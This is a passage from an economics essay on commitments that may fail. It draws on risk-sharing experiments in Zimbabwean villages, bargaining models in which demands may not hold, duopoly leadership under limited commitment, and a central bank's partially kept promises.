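| Public leaving | 183 | 36% | 1 of 34 | 10–13% |

"Winners" here are group members who drew the higher of their gamble's two payoffs. Nobody who drew the lower payoff left. (Barr's text implies that 32% of people joined under public leaving, but her count of 66 out of 183 gives 36%.)

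A winner had a moderate temptation to leave. Suppose two partners both chose the gamble that paid 300 or 60, and one won 300. He did not yet know his partner's result, so he could expect an average of 240 from sharing and would gain 60 by leaving. If he left and his partner had drawn 60, she would go home with 60 instead of 180. In a group of ten making the same choice, a winner could expect only 192 from sharing and would gain 108 by leaving.

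A selfish player in a single round should always leave the group after winning, yet 25 of the 32 winners (78%) who could do so in secret stayed. They may have cared about their partners or wanted to avoid guilt. Their partners had little chance of catching them because, as Barr, Dekker and Fafchamps explain in *Who Shares Risk with Whom under Different Enforcement Mechanisms?* (2011), a leaver in a group of two could always claim to have chosen the same gamble as the other person and had the same result. Those who stayed are not a random sample of villagers, though, because people could refuse to form a group with anyone they distrusted.

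Weak enforcement cost villagers money mainly by keeping them from making agreements in the first place. Fewer of them joined groups when members could leave, and those who did join took no more risk than people playing alone. In groups that members could not leave, people took significantly more risk. Moving from the gamble paying 240 or 80 to the one paying 380 or 20 raised average winnings from 160 to 200, a difference worth a fifth of a day's wage.

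This caution suggests that few of the villagers mistook a weak agreement for a binding one. If many had, they would probably have gambled as boldly as members of the binding groups. The seven winners who left secretly may have planned from the start to leave if they won, or they may have meant to share until they saw the money. The experiment did not record their intentions.

### Why public leaving did not produce more sharing

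Making people leave in public seems to have deterred them, since only one winner left. Yet villagers formed smaller groups under this rule than under secret leaving, although one might expect the deterrent to produce more and larger groups. Nobody joined a group of more than five, while some groups under secret leaving had ten members. The difference in group size was statistically significant. The difference in how many people joined was small, and Barr's estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

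Barr suggests that some villagers did not trust themselves. A person who expects to be tempted to leave after winning, and who would be ashamed to be seen leaving, can protect herself by never joining. Refusing to join would then itself be a precommitment. Other people may have worried more about their partners. If a friend leaves publicly, a quarrel may be hard to avoid, but if people can leave in secret, everyone can give each other the benefit of the doubt. Barr and Genicot offer two similar explanations, that people's preferences change over time or that punishing a defector also harms the punishers.

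Some evidence favors the explanation that punishment is costly. Barr and colleagues studied who grouped with whom in 14 of the villages. Members of the same economic organization, such as a cooperative, often joined the same group when nobody could leave or when leaving was secret, but tended not to when leaving was public. A quarrel could have damaged an organization they both depended on, so they had good reason to avoid grouping together. People who were related by marriage or belonged to the same religious group were more likely to group together when leaving was public, perhaps because their communities already had accepted ways of shaming people who broke promises.

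Later experiments with similar rules also suggest that existing relationships matter. In *Risk Pooling, Risk Preferences, and Social Networks*, Attanasio, Barr and colleagues (2011) ran the secret-leaving version with more than 2,000 people in 70 Colombian communities. Close friends and relatives were over three times as likely as other pairs to join the same group. In *Natural Disaster and Risk-Sharing Behavior*, Islam, Leister and colleagues used the Zimbabwean design in 45 Bangladeshi villages, 24 of which a cyclone had flooded in 2009. People in the flooded villages chose riskier gambles and formed smaller groups, but they were less likely to leave under either rule that allowed it. The researchers attribute this to stronger social norms after the disaster. The comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups, because people in the flooded and dry villages also differed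 in other ways.

A game with a researcher's money may not resemble helping a neighbor through a bad harvest. In five Zimbabwean villages, Barr compared the groups people formed in the game with records of who had given or received help in real life. The two overlapped more than chance would predict in four villages, but only by a lenient standard of significance, and she ran two tests for each village, which made a chance finding more likely.

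### Repeated sharing between strangers

The Zimbabwean villagers played for shared winnings only once, although they would go on living together. Charness and Genicot had anonymous pairs of strangers play repeatedly in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, each member of a pair received a fixed income, and one of them, chosen at random, received another 200 units. Either could then transfer money to the other. Each pair had an 80% chance of continuing to another round in some sessions and a 90% chance in others. The researchers paid everyone for one randomly chosen round, so nobody could rely on good and bad rounds averaging out.

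The theory implies that people should share more if they are more likely to meet again, and participants did. The lucky partner gave an average of 23.71 units when the chance of continuing was 80% and 49.49 when it was 90%. Transfers also shrank as a match went on at 80% but held steady at 90%. People who had taken fewer risks in a separate investment task gave more, as one would expect if they valued insurance more. Participants also gave more to partners who had started generously.

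These transfers were still well below what self-interest would have allowed. When both partners had a fixed income of 70, equal sharing required the lucky one to hand over 100. For people with the square-root utility used above, a transfer of 100 would have been self-enforcing when the chance of continuing was 90%, and a transfer of about 73 when it was 80%. These pairs actually transferred an average of 55 and 28, respectively. The participants' attitudes to risk may have differed from the square root. They also could not talk, so they had to find out through their transfers whether the other person wanted to share.

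Charness and Genicot also found that participants with unequal incomes shared less than those with equal incomes, which the theory did not predict. Under many common assumptions about utility, giving one partner a higher fixed income should increase sharing, because the poorer partner has much to lose if it stops. Charness and Genicot suggest that unequal pairs may have found it harder to coordinate or may not have felt that they belonged to the same group. Participants could not make promises, so the experiment shows that the prospect of future dealings supports sharing, but not how much an explicit agreement would add.

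### Staying ignorant on purpose

If an agreement fails because of what people learn, they could try not to learn it. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti, 2000) showed that a person with present bias may sensibly turn down free information for this reason.

Suppose a pleasure worth 40 today will later cause harm of either 60 or 120, with equal chances. Planning ahead, a person wants to abstain in both cases, but when the time comes she counts later harm at half its size (β = 0.5). If she does not know how harmful the pleasure is, she expects harm of 90, counts it as 45, and abstains. If she learns that the harm is 60, she counts it as 30 and gives in, for a loss of 20 by her own earlier judgement. If she learns that it is 120, she abstains, as she would have anyway. Finding out can therefore only hurt her. If there were also a chance that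 the harm was below 40, the information would have some value, and she would have to weigh that against the risk of giving in.

Avoiding the information protects her only if she cannot get it at the last moment. On the day, she would like to look, because she might discover that the harm is only 60 and feel free to indulge. There are similar reasons not to look in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about whether to pay after losing a coin toss, and in bargaining, where not knowing a rival's plans can help.

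When people avoid information in experiments, they often do so to escape an obligation rather than to keep one. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), let participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When participants could see that taking $6 left another person with $1 and taking $5 gave that person $5, 74% took the $5. In a second version, there was an even chance that the other person's two payoffs were swapped, and participants could find out for free by clicking a button. Forty-four percent did not click. Among participants whose $6 would leave the other person with $1, only about 38% took the $5.

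*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined many experiments of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, and found the same pattern. About 40% of participants avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. A winner who doesn't know how badly his partner has done may likewise find it easier to break a promise to share, although not knowing that he himself had won would help him keep it. The Zimbabwean winners who left their groups knew their own results but not their partners', which may have given them an excuse to leave.

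A winner also cannot stay ignorant for long if he has to collect the money himself, and once he knows, he has the same reason to leave as if he had known from the start. It is more reliable to have somebody else hold the money, as the researchers did for the binding groups in Zimbabwe. In the single-round example, an outsider would only need to hold 50 of the winner's 100 and keep it if the winner refused to share. Leaving would then give the winner 50, the same as staying. Karaivanov (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Escrow*, finds in a preliminary model that withholding part of people's income improves insurance when they might otherwise leave, in some cases until they are fully insured. Withholding income does not help when people can hide what they earn.

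The Zimbabwean winners saw their results before deciding whether to stay, and the laboratory participants who avoided information had promised nothing. In none of these experiments could people who had agreed to share keep their own results hidden from themselves until the money was divided. Researchers would need to combine the two designs to find out whether people would choose not to see their results so that they keep their promise, and whether they would resist looking.

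## Bargaining demands that may not hold

People who promise to share their luck want the same thing when they promise. In a negotiation, one side commits itself in order to take more from the other, which may be doing the same. Each announces a demand and tries to set up a penalty for itself if it settles for less. A side drops its demand if the penalty turns out to be small, but if neither side can back down, they lose the whole deal.

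### Tying one's own hands

Schelling described union officials who plan to insist on a wage of $2 and expect the company to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that negotiators who bring back much less are incompetent. The officials might then lose their positions if they settled for $1.60, and the company knows it. Governments do something similar when they stir up public opinion before international talks, or send negotiators whose instructions only the legislature can change.

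A bargainer needs publicity to stake its reputation on a demand, so an opponent with no public audience of its own may try to keep the talks secret. Having other negotiations under way also helps. A union that deals with many companies can plausibly argue that a concession to one would hurt it with the rest, while a company that deals with only one union can't make this argument.

Schelling noticed that neither side, not even the one that made it, can be entirely sure how strong such a commitment is. Both sides may also use the tactic at once. He imagined two people bargaining by letter in a culture where the words "cross my heart" make an offer final. If their letters cross in the mail and their demands are incompatible, neither can retreat and there is no sale.

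### How rational parties reach an impasse

Vincent Crawford formalized Schelling's idea in 1982. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) simplifies the model slightly. Two parties have 100 to divide and announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each party gets what it asked for plus half of anything left over. If they add up to more, each party privately learns what it would cost to back down. With probability *q*, the cost is more than 100, so the party will not back down. Otherwise the cost is zero. Each party then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other offered. If both stick, they get nothing. If both back down, each gets the other's offer plus half of what remains.

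Suppose *q* is 25% and each party can demand either 50 or 60. With these numbers, a party that can back down for free always does better by backing down after a clash, so they reach an impasse only when neither can. A party's average payoff is then:

| Own demand | Other party demands 50 | Other party demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 42.2 |
| 60 | 51.6 | 46.9 |

Each party does better by asking for 60, whatever the other does. Both therefore ask for 60, and they average 46.9 each when they could have had 50. The difference comes from the one case in 16 in which neither can back down. Both parties have judged the odds correctly, but each is betting that it will be the only one unable to back down.

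Dutta shows that this holds beyond the example. Game theorists call a pair of strategies an equilibrium if neither party could gain by changing only its own strategy. For any *q* between 0 and 1, the model has an equilibrium in which the parties reach an impasse with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse.

### When less reliable commitments do less harm

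Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a starker result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). In their model, each party either stays flexible or pays a small cost, *c*, to try to commit to a demand. Each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*. A party whose attempt fails remains flexible and can still accept the other's terms. A committed party that meets a flexible one gets its full demand. Two committed parties with incompatible demands get nothing. Two flexible parties divide the 100 according to a split they both know in advance, which is equal in this example.

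If *q* is below 1 and *c* is small enough, both parties try to commit to the entire 100, and they end in conflict with probability *q*². At a *q* of 0.9, that is 81% of the time. At 0.5, it is 25%. To prove this, one repeatedly removes any option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other party does:

1. Trying to commit to 50 or less is never worthwhile. A flexible party does at least as well against every opponent and saves the cost.
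2. Every remaining attempt is for more than 50, so two successful commitments always clash. A commitment therefore pays only against a flexible opponent, who gives up however much the committed party demanded. Because any attempt can fail, there is always some chance of meeting a flexible opponent, and it is best to demand all 100.
3. The parties now choose between demanding 100 and staying flexible. Against a flexible opponent, an attempt adds 50*q* − *c* to a party's average payoff. Against an opponent who is also demanding 100, it adds 50*q*(1 − *q*) − *c*, because the party gets 100 instead of 50 whenever its own attempt succeeds and the other one fails. As long as *c* is below 50*q*(1 − *q*), which is 12.5 at a *q* of 0.5 and 4.5 at 0.9, both parties make the attempt.

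The risk of conflict does not deter them because a party that gives in to a demand for everything gets nothing anyway. The results for three values of *q*, before subtracting *c*, are:

| *q* | Both committed, no deal | One side takes everything | Neither committed, equal split | Average for each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 18% | 81% | 49.5 |

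The two sides are jointly better off with commitments that often fail, and would do better still if neither could commit at all, since they would then get 50 each and save the cost. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur finds similarly that in a related model, as both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the generalized Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains without wasting any.

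Each side still wants its *own* commitments to be reliable. Suppose both start with a *q* of 0.5 and one side raises its own to 0.9. Its average rises from 37.5 to 47.5, while the other side's falls to 7.5. The other side can then raise its average slightly by doing the same, which leaves both at 9.5.

When commitments are perfectly reliable (*q* is 1), a party that expects the other to commit to everything does better to stay flexible and save *c*. This leaves three outcomes. In two of them, one side takes everything and the other gives way, which is unfair but wastes little. In the third, both sides commit so often that conflict is very likely. If *c* is 1, each commits 98% of the time and they clash 96% of the time. A slight chance that commitments fail can therefore make matters worse, because it removes the two outcomes in which one side gives way. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict,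 and Status Quo in Bargaining*, explains why moderate demands also disappear when *q* is 1. A party does better to commit to 100 with a probability of 80%, and otherwise stay flexible, than to commit to 80.

These results assume that attempting a commitment costs little, that a successful commitment is permanent, and that the parties can commit only before they negotiate. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) changes the last two assumptions. In its model, the parties take turns making offers, and both can commit before each round, but their commitments lapse when the round ends. With these changes, the parties agree immediately. The proposer has no reason to commit, because it can wait to see what the receiver insists on and then offer exactly that. The receiver insists on the largest share that the proposer would rather give up than wait another round.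 When the game can last many rounds, commitments cost almost nothing, and each party values next round's payoff at 90% of this round's, the receiver gets about 53%. Without commitments, the proposer would get that share.

### Whether a party is stuck depends on what it would get

Dutta objects that Ellingsen and Miettinen fix the chance of success in advance, regardless of how much each side demands. A negotiator who faces a penalty for retreating can still choose to retreat, and her choice depends on what the other side's demand leaves her. If her opponent demands 90, she gets 10 by conceding, so a penalty of 15 is enough to stop her. If he demands 60, she gets 40, and the same penalty will not stop her. Suppose her penalty is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. A larger demand then strengthens her commitment, because she would prefer conceding to an impasse 40% of the time if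 he demands 60 but only 10% of the time if he demands 90.

Dutta studies a version of Crawford's model in which the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both parties learn both costs, with tiny errors, before deciding whether to back down. Neither party can sustain a demand for everything. If both face the same uncertain cost, they never reach an impasse. When either could back down, the one who demanded more does, so each wants to demand slightly less than the other. If their costs are independent, they also avoid an impasse as long as high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution. If low costs are more likely than that, an impasse remains possible.

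The prediction is fragile, because impasses return if the cost can only be zero or prohibitive, even when both parties can see both costs. Dutta also gives an example in which an impasse occurs because the parties observe the costs without error. But the comparison suggests that commitments are most dangerous when they hold either completely or not at all, since a bargainer who faces a moderate cost can still respond to a reasonable offer.

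Parties often learn each other's costs before they decide whether to give in. Dutta's example is a 2011 dispute in India in which the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew beforehand which side the public would favor. Hazare attracted so much support that he would have lost credibility by retreating. The government had less sympathy to lose, and it backed down.

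If both parties know from the outset how much each would lose by conceding, they can work out in advance who would give way. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, shows that they then agree without waste, and that a party gets a larger share if it would lose more by conceding. Schelling's union officials were after this advantage. If each party loses 1 for every unit it concedes from its announced demand, either may end up with between a third and two-thirds of the total. If one loses 3 per unit and the other still loses 1, the first gets between 60% and 80%.

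*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) extends the model to talks that can continue after a failed round. If the demands clash and neither side concedes, both lose time and then announce new demands. Bargainers who know each other well agree at once. Dutta models this familiarity by assuming that they drop any plan when another available plan would suit both of them better, which rules out mutually harmful standoffs. As the cost of conceding becomes very high, only one division remains possible, which depends on the two sides' patience and relative costs. Less familiar bargainers may take longer to agree. In some equilibria, they open with extreme demands and soften them round by round, though there is a limit to how long this can last.

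### More parties and repeated deals

A greedy demand is riskier when the others can reach a deal without the person who made it. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, study bargaining in groups of three or more. At the start of each round, every member can try to commit to rejecting any share below a chosen minimum, and each attempt has the same chance of holding. A randomly chosen member then makes a proposal, and the others vote on it.

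If a group needs unanimous consent, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay. If it needs anything less, even the consent of all but one, there is never any delay. Suppose one of five states insists on 40% of a shared fund. Under unanimity, the proposer has to pay that state or wait for its commitment to fail. If four votes are enough, the proposer can leave that state out and divide the money among the other four. Members therefore compete to be included by demanding less.

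Reliable commitments can help under unanimity, unlike in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. The group can avoid delay only if commitments are likely enough to hold and the group is small enough. This seems to be because a member who raises its demand gets the extra share only if another member's commitment fails and frees it up. If commitments hold 90% of the time, the chance that at least one other member's will fail is 19% in a group of three. In a group of 27, the size of the European Union, it is 94%, so members are much more tempted to raise their demands.

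Commitments can fail for reasons unrelated to the talks. Miettinen and Vanberg imagine a country that defends its position at a climate summit by arguing that each country should act in proportion to its emissions per person. New research then shows that its emissions are much higher than it thought. Its argument now supports a larger contribution, and its negotiators have an excuse to concede.

The European Commission complained in 2019 that the unanimity rule had blocked important tax and market proposals for years. Miettinen and Vanberg's model supports the complaint, but it covers only the harm caused by delay. They deliberately leave out the harm a majority can do by imposing a decision on the members it outvotes.

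Repeated dealings can also restrain demands, because each deal sets a precedent. In Pei's model, two parties divide a new sum in every period, and if neither commits, they repeat their most recent division. A party that stays flexible today risks having to accept nothing, and the other side can then treat that as the precedent. If the parties are patient and commitments cost little, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period. Committing to half protects each party from a bad precedent without threatening the other. If today's division had no effect on later ones, neither party would commit to less than the whole amount. However, commitments in the model never fail, and it also has equilibria in which the parties fight over everything.

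### Pretending to be stubborn

A party can also profit from a commitment it does not have, if others think it might. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, suppose that a few bargainers are obstinate, meaning that they always make the same demand and never accept less. Everybody else is flexible but can imitate them. Once a party shows that it is flexible, it soon has to give in, because its opponent can keep pretending to be obstinate and wait. Flexible parties therefore hold out, each hoping that the other will give in first.

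Suppose each side demands 60 out of 100, each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%, and each side has a 1% chance of being truly obstinate. A party that gives in gets 40, so it loses 0.4 by waiting another day. It is willing to wait only if there is at least a 2% chance each day that the other side will give in, which would get it an extra 20. Each side therefore concedes at a rate of about 2% a day. The longer both hold out, the more likely it is that each is facing an obstinate opponent. After about 230 days, they are sure of it and nobody concedes any more. A flexible party can expect only 40, the same as if it had given in on the first day, and the 20 left over after both sides get their 40 is lost.

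Modest demands do better in this contest. If one side asks for 50 and the other for 60, the party asking for 60 is in the weaker position, because its opponent would gain less by giving in and so has less to lose by holding out. The party asking for 60 must concede at the start with a probability of 60%. If the chance of obstinacy were one in a million, this would rise to 94%. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as obstinate people become rarer, if the parties can choose from a wide enough range of demands to imitate. Equally patient parties then split the total about evenly, and otherwise the more patient one gets more.

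Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, ran this game in a laboratory and introduced obstinate bargainers. The other participants imitated them, and the results broadly fit the theory. The imitators were bluffing, because they knew they could back down. If anyone was mistaken about how firm their demands were, it was their opponents.

### Experiments with firm and revocable demands

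Chen and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing demands that might not hold. In their experiment, as described in Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), one participant proposes how to divide a sum of money and another, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. Beforehand, the responder announces the smallest amount she will take and chooses how much she will have to pay if she accepts less.

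A responder who demands 5 and sets a cost of 2 for accepting less is not bound by her demand. If the proposer offers 4, she can accept, pay the 2 and still gain 2. If she sets the cost at 5 or more, she gains nothing by accepting an offer below 5. Many responders set a cost too low to bind them, although they could have set a higher one and proposers conceded more to those who did. Proposers could also commit, but responders did not adjust their own commitments when they learned what a proposer had done. The risk of an impasse seems to have had little influence on them.

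Chlaß and Miettinen ran an experiment with irrevocable commitments. Two participants had 12 euros to divide, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, only the responder could commit in advance to a minimum share. A selfish responder should have insisted on 10 euros, since the proposer would have had no reason to refuse, but responders asked for about half or slightly more. In another version, both could commit, and both tended to commit to half, although the proposer had nothing to gain by committing.

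After some practice, participants in these two versions wasted almost none of the money. In an ordinary version without commitments, they kept losing a significant amount because responders rejected low offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. Firm commitments seem to have helped people coordinate on a fair division, much as they do in Pei's model. The results make it less likely that people who gain the power to commit will demand everything, but they don't refute Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction about commitments that sometimes fail, because none of these commitments could fail.

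Chlaß and Miettinen also cite an experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy (2001), who let participants bargain through delegates. Whichever side sent a delegate did better, as long as the other side could see what the delegate stood to gain. This supports Schelling's advice to send someone with their own reasons to stand firm.

### What a collapsed demand costs

A negotiator who backs down from a demand usually ends up worse off than if she had asked for less at the start. Suppose she demands 70 out of 100 and her opponent demands 60, which leaves 40 for her. She believes she will lose 2 in support for every unit she concedes. Accepting 40 would mean conceding 30 units and losing 60 in support, so she considers herself committed to her demand. When she has to decide, however, she loses only 1 per unit. She accepts the 40 and loses 30 in support, none of which goes to her opponent. This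 leaves her with 10, when she could have had 40 by asking for 40 at the start.

If a bargainer's opponent cannot back down, she may be lucky that her commitment was weaker than she thought, because a binding one would have left them both with nothing. Other people share the loss when a deal fails. In Schelling's example, union officials risk their own positions, but if the company refuses to pay $2, the members go on strike and lose their wages.

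This negotiator's mistake could not happen in most of the models above, because their bargainers know how likely their commitments are to hold. Overconfident bargainers could also turn down good settlements. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, if the true *q* is 0.5 on both sides but each side thinks its own *q* is 0.9, each expects to average 47.5 and would reject a guaranteed 45, although both will average 37.5.

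The laboratory experiments do not show how common such mistakes are. Chen and colleagues' participants chose their own penalty for backing down, so they knew exactly what it was. A union official who has spent weeks stirring up the members may not find out how angry they are until after signing for $1.60.

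## A firm and a central bank that can bind themselves only in part

In the bargaining models, unreliable commitments did damage partly because both sides tried to commit, which led to an impasse with probability *q*². When only one side can commit, this clash cannot occur, and partial commitment usually gives that side part of the benefit of full commitment. But a firm that must rule out some of its options can end up worse off than a firm that can rule out none. A central bank that keeps its plans only some of the time still gains from making them, though economists' estimates of the gain differ widely.

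### Two firms choosing how much to produce

Suppose two firms make the same product, and its price is 4 minus their total output. Producing *q* units costs a firm 3*q* − 0.4*q*². If one firm, the leader, produces *x* and the other, the follower, produces *y*, the leader's profit is

*x* − *xy* − 0.6*x*².

The follower's profit has the same formula with *x* and *y* swapped. Each firm's output lowers the price for both, so the follower produces less if it expects the leader to produce more. Its best output is (1 − *x*)/1.2, or zero if *x* is 1 or more.

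If the firms choose at the same time and neither can commit, each produces 5/11 (about 0.455) and earns 0.124, which is the Cournot outcome. If the leader can first commit to an exact output that the follower observes, it does best to produce 1. The follower then stays out of the market and the leader earns 0.4, which is the Stackelberg outcome. The leader needs the commitment because, once the follower has stayed out, the leader could earn slightly more (0.417) by cutting its output to 0.83, and a follower that expected this cut would enter.

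*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) showed that a leader that can fully commit to any strategy, including a random one, does at least as well as when both sides move at once. But real firms can often commit only loosely. For example, a firm with a patent may make early investments that narrow its later choices without settling them. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) models this with a leader that publicly chooses a *set* of outputs, then picks one from that set at the same time as the follower chooses its own output.

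This often works as one would expect. Suppose the leader can commit either to producing at least 1.5 or to producing less than that. It commits to at least 1.5, produces exactly that amount, keeps the follower out and earns 0.15, which is between the Cournot and Stackelberg profits. A minimum of 1 would earn it the full 0.4.

### How partial commitment can be worse than none

Bizzotto and colleagues also give an example in which the leader must choose between two sets of outputs. The "middle" set runs from just above 1/8 up to 1/3. The "split" set contains outputs from 0 to 1/8 and outputs above 1/3, up to 5/3. In one equilibrium, the leader chooses the middle set, produces 1/3 and earns only 0.081. The follower expects this, produces 0.556 and earns 0.185.

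The leader seems to have an easy escape. The split set contains 5/11, so the leader could choose that set and try to earn the Cournot profit of 0.124. But the follower has to choose its own output knowing only the set. If it expects the leader to produce 1/8, it produces 0.729. The leader's options are then:

| Leader's output | Leader's profit if the follower produces 0.729 |
|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.0245 |
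| 0.226 (the best output, but outside the split set) | 0.0306 |
| Just above 1/3 | 0.0236 |
| 5/11 | −0.0009 |

The leader's best available output is 1/8, as the follower expected. Because the leader foresees this, it settles for the middle set and 0.081.

The trap depends on the gap in the split set. The leader cannot move up slightly from 1/8, and a jump to more than 1/3 is too big to be worthwhile. Now suppose the leader chose from a continuous range of outputs that included 5/11. If the follower expected any other output in the range, the leader would want to produce an amount slightly closer to 5/11, and it could, so only an expectation of 5/11 can be correct. If the available sets divide the leader's outputs into continuous ranges, one of them must include 5/11, so the leader can always secure 0.124.

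The leader would be equally safe if it could also choose the whole range from 0 to 5/3, which amounts to not committing. It is worse off because it must accept one of the two restrictions.

In the other equilibrium, the follower expects 5/11 when it sees the split set, and the leader earns 0.124. The follower arguably *should* expect 5/11, since a leader that planned to produce 1/8 would have done better with the middle set. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. Bizzotto and colleagues show that it does not always help the leader. In another of their examples, the set that the leader rejects has only one equilibrium, so the follower learns nothing about the leader's plans from the rejection.

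Overlapping ranges can also leave a leader worse off than it would be without commitment when there are several Cournot outcomes. Suppose two firms with complementary businesses choose locations along a road running from 0 to 1 and want to be near each other. Without commitment, they can settle together at either end or in the middle, and each of these outcomes is worth 0.5 to the leader. Suppose instead that the leader must rule out either the top quarter of the road or the bottom quarter. If it rules out the top quarter, the follower may expect it to go as far as it can, to 0.75, and locate at 1. The leader's best reply is then 0.75, which is worth only 0.34. Ruling out the bottom quarter can lead to the mirror image of this outcome.

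These examples are contrived, and few firms will face a menu like the middle and split sets. But Bizzotto and colleagues show that the problem can arise whenever two firms in this kind of market respond strongly enough to each other. In the first example, each firm cuts its output by 0.83 units for every extra unit it expects from the other, which is more than enough. With the worst possible menu, the leader could earn as little as 0.064, about half its Cournot profit.

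### When the follower cannot see clearly

The same outcomes can arise if the leader commits to an exact output but the follower learns only which set it belongs to. Bizzotto and colleagues prove this under a standard restriction on what the follower may believe. A fully binding commitment can therefore give a firm little advantage if the other firm cannot observe it precisely.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, had reached a more extreme conclusion, that even a slight chance of the follower misreading the leader's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. A game that Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, later used in an experiment illustrates why. The leader and the follower each choose S or C, and earn these amounts in German marks:

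| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | Leader 4.80, follower 2.40 | Leader 1.60, follower 0.80 |
| Leader chooses C | Leader 6.40, follower 3.20 | Leader 3.20, follower 4.80 |

The follower does best by copying the leader. The leader earns more from C than from S whatever the follower does. If they choose at the same time, both therefore choose C and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader commits to S, the follower copies it, and the leader gets 4.80.

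Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader chose S, it will treat a report of C as a mistake and choose S anyway. But then the leader can switch to C and earn 6.40, so the follower should not have been certain. In the only equilibrium where neither side randomizes, both choose C and the follower ignores the report.

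Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomize. Suppose the leader chooses S 99% of the time. A report of C is then equally likely to be true or mistaken, so the follower is indifferent and can respond to it with S 49% of the time. The leader then earns an average of 4.78 from either choice, almost as much as with perfect observation. Van Damme and Hurkens proved that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small, and they proposed a theory of how players choose among equilibria under which they would choose this one. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to more players and found that, apart from special cases, at least one of the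 outcomes possible with perfect observation survives a little noise.

Huck and Müller's experiment mostly supported van Damme and Hurkens. Students in Berlin played the game for five rounds, with a new partner each round. When reports were wrong 1% of the time, 13 of the 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the last. When reports were wrong 10% of the time, 7 of 20 chose S in the first round and 14 in the last. In a separate ten-round session with 10% noise, the number choosing S rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. The leaders seem to have learned that followers believed the reports. Across the noisy games, followers who received a report of S chose C only 7.5% of the time, although in Bagwell's equilibrium they would always have chosen it. Huck and Müller caution that commitment might be worth less in markets where firms have more than two options.

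A small cost of observing the leader's choice can have much the same effect as noise. A follower that is sure of that choice has no reason to pay to check it, and without a check the leader has no reason to stick to S. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost reduces the value of commitment to zero if both sides are fully rational. Commitment regains its value if the players sometimes make mistakes.

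### A central bank's promise

People notice a central bank's announcements but may doubt that it will act on them. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described economic planning as "a game against rational economic agents". Their example of the storm-prone area illustrates a problem that economists call time inconsistency.

Suppose a rise in oil prices will push inflation 5 points above the central bank's target this year and have no direct effect next year. The bank can lower inflation by one point for each point it holds output below normal. Firms and workers also look ahead when they set prices and wages, so each point of inflation they expect next year adds a point this year. The bank wants to minimize its total loss, where each year's loss is the square of inflation's gap from the target plus the square of output's gap from normal.

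If the bank can promise nothing, people expect inflation to be on target next year. The bank's best choice is then to hold output 2.5 points below normal this year, which leaves inflation 2.5 points above target and gives the bank a loss of 12.5.

With full commitment, the bank would also promise to hold output 1 point below normal next year, which would bring inflation 1 point below target. Because people expect this, they raise prices and wages less this year. The bank can then get inflation down to 2 points above target with an output gap of only 2 points. Its loss over both years is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10.

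By next year, however, the promise has already affected this year's prices. Keeping it would now add 2 to the bank's loss, while dropping it would add nothing, so the bank would like to cancel the slump. If people expect this, they ignore the promise and the loss is 12.5 again.

This is a two-year version of a model in Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*. The central bank in their model is tempted to break its promise only because people's expectations matter. It is not trying to push output above its sustainable level, which is a better-known source of broken promises about inflation. Schaumburg and Tambalotti point out that the temptation grows with the depth of the recession the bank has promised.

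### Keeping the plan with some probability

Economists long treated a central bank as either fully committed or unable to commit at all ("discretion"). Schaumburg and Tambalotti developed an intermediate case that William Roberds had explored in 1987. Each quarter there is a fixed chance that a new central banker takes over, drops the old promises and makes the best new plan. Everyone knows this chance and takes it into account. Debortoli and Nunes later extended this approach under the name "loose commitment". A plan might also lapse because the bank's committee changes members, or because politicians or the financial industry pressure the bank.

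In the two-year example, let γ be the chance that the bank keeps its promise next year. The lowest average loss it can achieve is 25/(2 + γ/2):

| Chance of keeping the promise | Inflation above target this year | Output below normal this year | Slump promised for next year | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
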